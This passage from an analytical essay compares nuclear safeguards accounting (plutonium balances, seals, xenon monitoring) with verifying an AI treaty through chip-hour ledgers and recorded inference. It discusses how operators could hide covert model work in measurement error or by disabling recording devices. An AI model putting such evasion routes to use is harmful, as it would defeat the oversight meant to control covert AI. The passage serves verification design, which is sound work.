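Inspectors can draw up the balance more often, so less plutonium passes through the plant between measurements. The table assumes the 8-tonne plant, a 1 percent error in each balance, and an alarm threshold that would be crossed in 5 percent of balances even if no plutonium were diverted.

| Balance | Plutonium handled | Typical error | Chance of an alarm if 8 kg disappears at once | False alarms a year |
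| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 6% | 0.05 |
| Monthly | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 33% | 0.6 |
| Weekly | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | over 99% | 2.6 |

The weekly figures are optimistic because they ignore the error in measuring plutonium that stays in pipes and tanks, and that error does not shrink when balances are taken more often. A thief could also take 154 grams a week for a year instead of 8 kilograms at once. Each weekly balance would then have about a 6 percent chance of raising an alarm, compared with 5 percent when no plutonium is missing.

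If the weekly errors were independent, adding up the weeks would give an error for the year of about 11 kilograms instead of 80, and the chance of an alarm would rise to 18 percent. If the same faulty scale caused the error every week, adding up the weeks would not help. The AI verifier has the same problem when it repeats a test whose false alarms have lasting causes.

Inspectors therefore supplement the balance with cameras and container seals, so that plutonium cannot leave unseen between measurements. A seal on a full container is especially useful because inspectors need not weigh the contents again if the seal is intact. These measures detect removal directly, whatever the size of the measurement error.

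Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths and analyze the particles they pick up, which is a form of environmental sampling. This works well where a state has declared no plutonium work, because even a few particles would contradict the declaration. Finding plutonium on a wall means very little in a plant that openly handles tonnes of it. Environmental sampling has therefore done more to expose undeclared activity at other sites than to make a declared plant's accounts more precise.

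Critics argue that the remaining gap is still too large. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits an argument by a researcher named Miller, who considered the IAEA's detection goals a fair test of whether safeguards work. It notes that the goals had not changed since, although the IAEA no longer applied them everywhere. If safeguards must detect the loss of one significant quantity, a material balance for a large plutonium plant falls far short, and the case for the plant depends on seals, cameras and inspectors.

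The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks the significant quantity for plutonium is too high and has proposed cutting it about eightfold, to roughly 1 kilogram, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The 80-kilogram error would then equal about 80 significant quantities, and inspectors would struggle to detect the loss of one even with the weekly balance in the table.

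### Where the comparison with AI holds

Plutonium accounts and the ledger for AI chips both become less useful as lawful activity grows, because the error in the total grows too, while the amount needed to do harm stays the same. Nuclear inspectors therefore added evidence that does not depend on the total, such as seals. The closest equivalents for AI are the random checks of individual records, though a verifier needs more checks as lawful traffic grows.

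The xenon case supports the view that a treaty should restrict lawful activity as well as require its declaration. Chimney readings reduced the background from a cooperating plant about tenfold at best, whereas an emission limit could reduce it by a factor of hundreds or thousands. But the plants have had a voluntary limit since 2013, and at least one still emits hundreds of times more than that limit. Restrictions on AI use would face the same resistance from far richer companies.

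Test-ban monitors can also use seismic stations to detect the shaking from an underground explosion. They therefore need xenon mainly to confirm that a suspicious event was nuclear, and they know when and where to look for it. A verifier looking for a covert model would usually have no such lead, though it might if a witness came forward or the model's effects became visible.

Lawful background activity is also growing much faster in AI than in medical isotope production. Bowyer puts annual growth in production of the main medical isotope at about 1.5 percent between 2015 and 2018. At the pace China reported early in 2026, AI use grows about 40 percent in three months. Several years of measurements can establish the normal xenon levels at a station, but an AI verifier's record of normal use would be out of date within months.

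### Where it fails

Plutonium lasts, so inspectors who doubt last year's balance can stop the plant, flush out the pipes and weigh everything again. At Tokaimura, officials could calculate a shortfall covering a quarter of a century because the plutonium and the records of its arrival still existed.

Unlike nuclear activity, computation leaves no residue, since a chip is the same whatever it computed. Inspectors can count the chips afterwards, but they can't measure the work the chips have done. A verifier therefore has to measure the work while it happens or rely on a record made at the time.

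The balance equation does not work for models either, because copying a model's weights, unlike removing plutonium, leaves the original intact. Even the most precise account of models would show nothing missing, so a verifier can apply the equation only to chips and the hours they run.

Chip-hours are also harder to measure than plutonium. In the earlier ledger, an operator that reached 55 percent utilization when the verifier assumed 50 freed about 9 percent of its inference hours for covert work, compared with the 1 percent error assumed for the plutonium plant. Better sensors may reduce this error, but after decades of improvements in nuclear measurement, the error at a large plant still amounts to enough plutonium for many bombs.

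The harmful quantity is also less stable for AI than for nuclear weapons. A bomb needs roughly as much plutonium as it did decades ago, so the IAEA could leave its significant quantity unchanged. Within six months, better software can cut the number of chips a covert model needs by more than half. A treaty that set a significant quantity in chips would have to revise it often and renegotiate it each time.

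However, AI verifiers have an advantage that nuclear inspectors lack. They can rerun a recorded piece of inference and, with the right software settings, get a bit-for-bit identical result. Chemists cannot dissolve the same fuel twice to compare the grams of plutonium, and meteorologists cannot replay the wind that carried xenon to a station. A verifier can therefore check whether a permitted model's declared answer is exactly right, whereas a declared plutonium shipment can be checked only to within a margin of error.

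This advantage covers only recorded work, which makes a gap in the records more serious for AI than for plutonium. If a camera in a plutonium store fails for a week, inspectors can open the store and count the containers, but if the device that records a data center's traffic fails, they have no way to find out later what the chips did. An operator could also cause the failure deliberately. A treaty would therefore need a rule that chips stop working whenever their recording equipment does, with enough spare recording equipment that an honest operator rarely loses a day's business to a fault.
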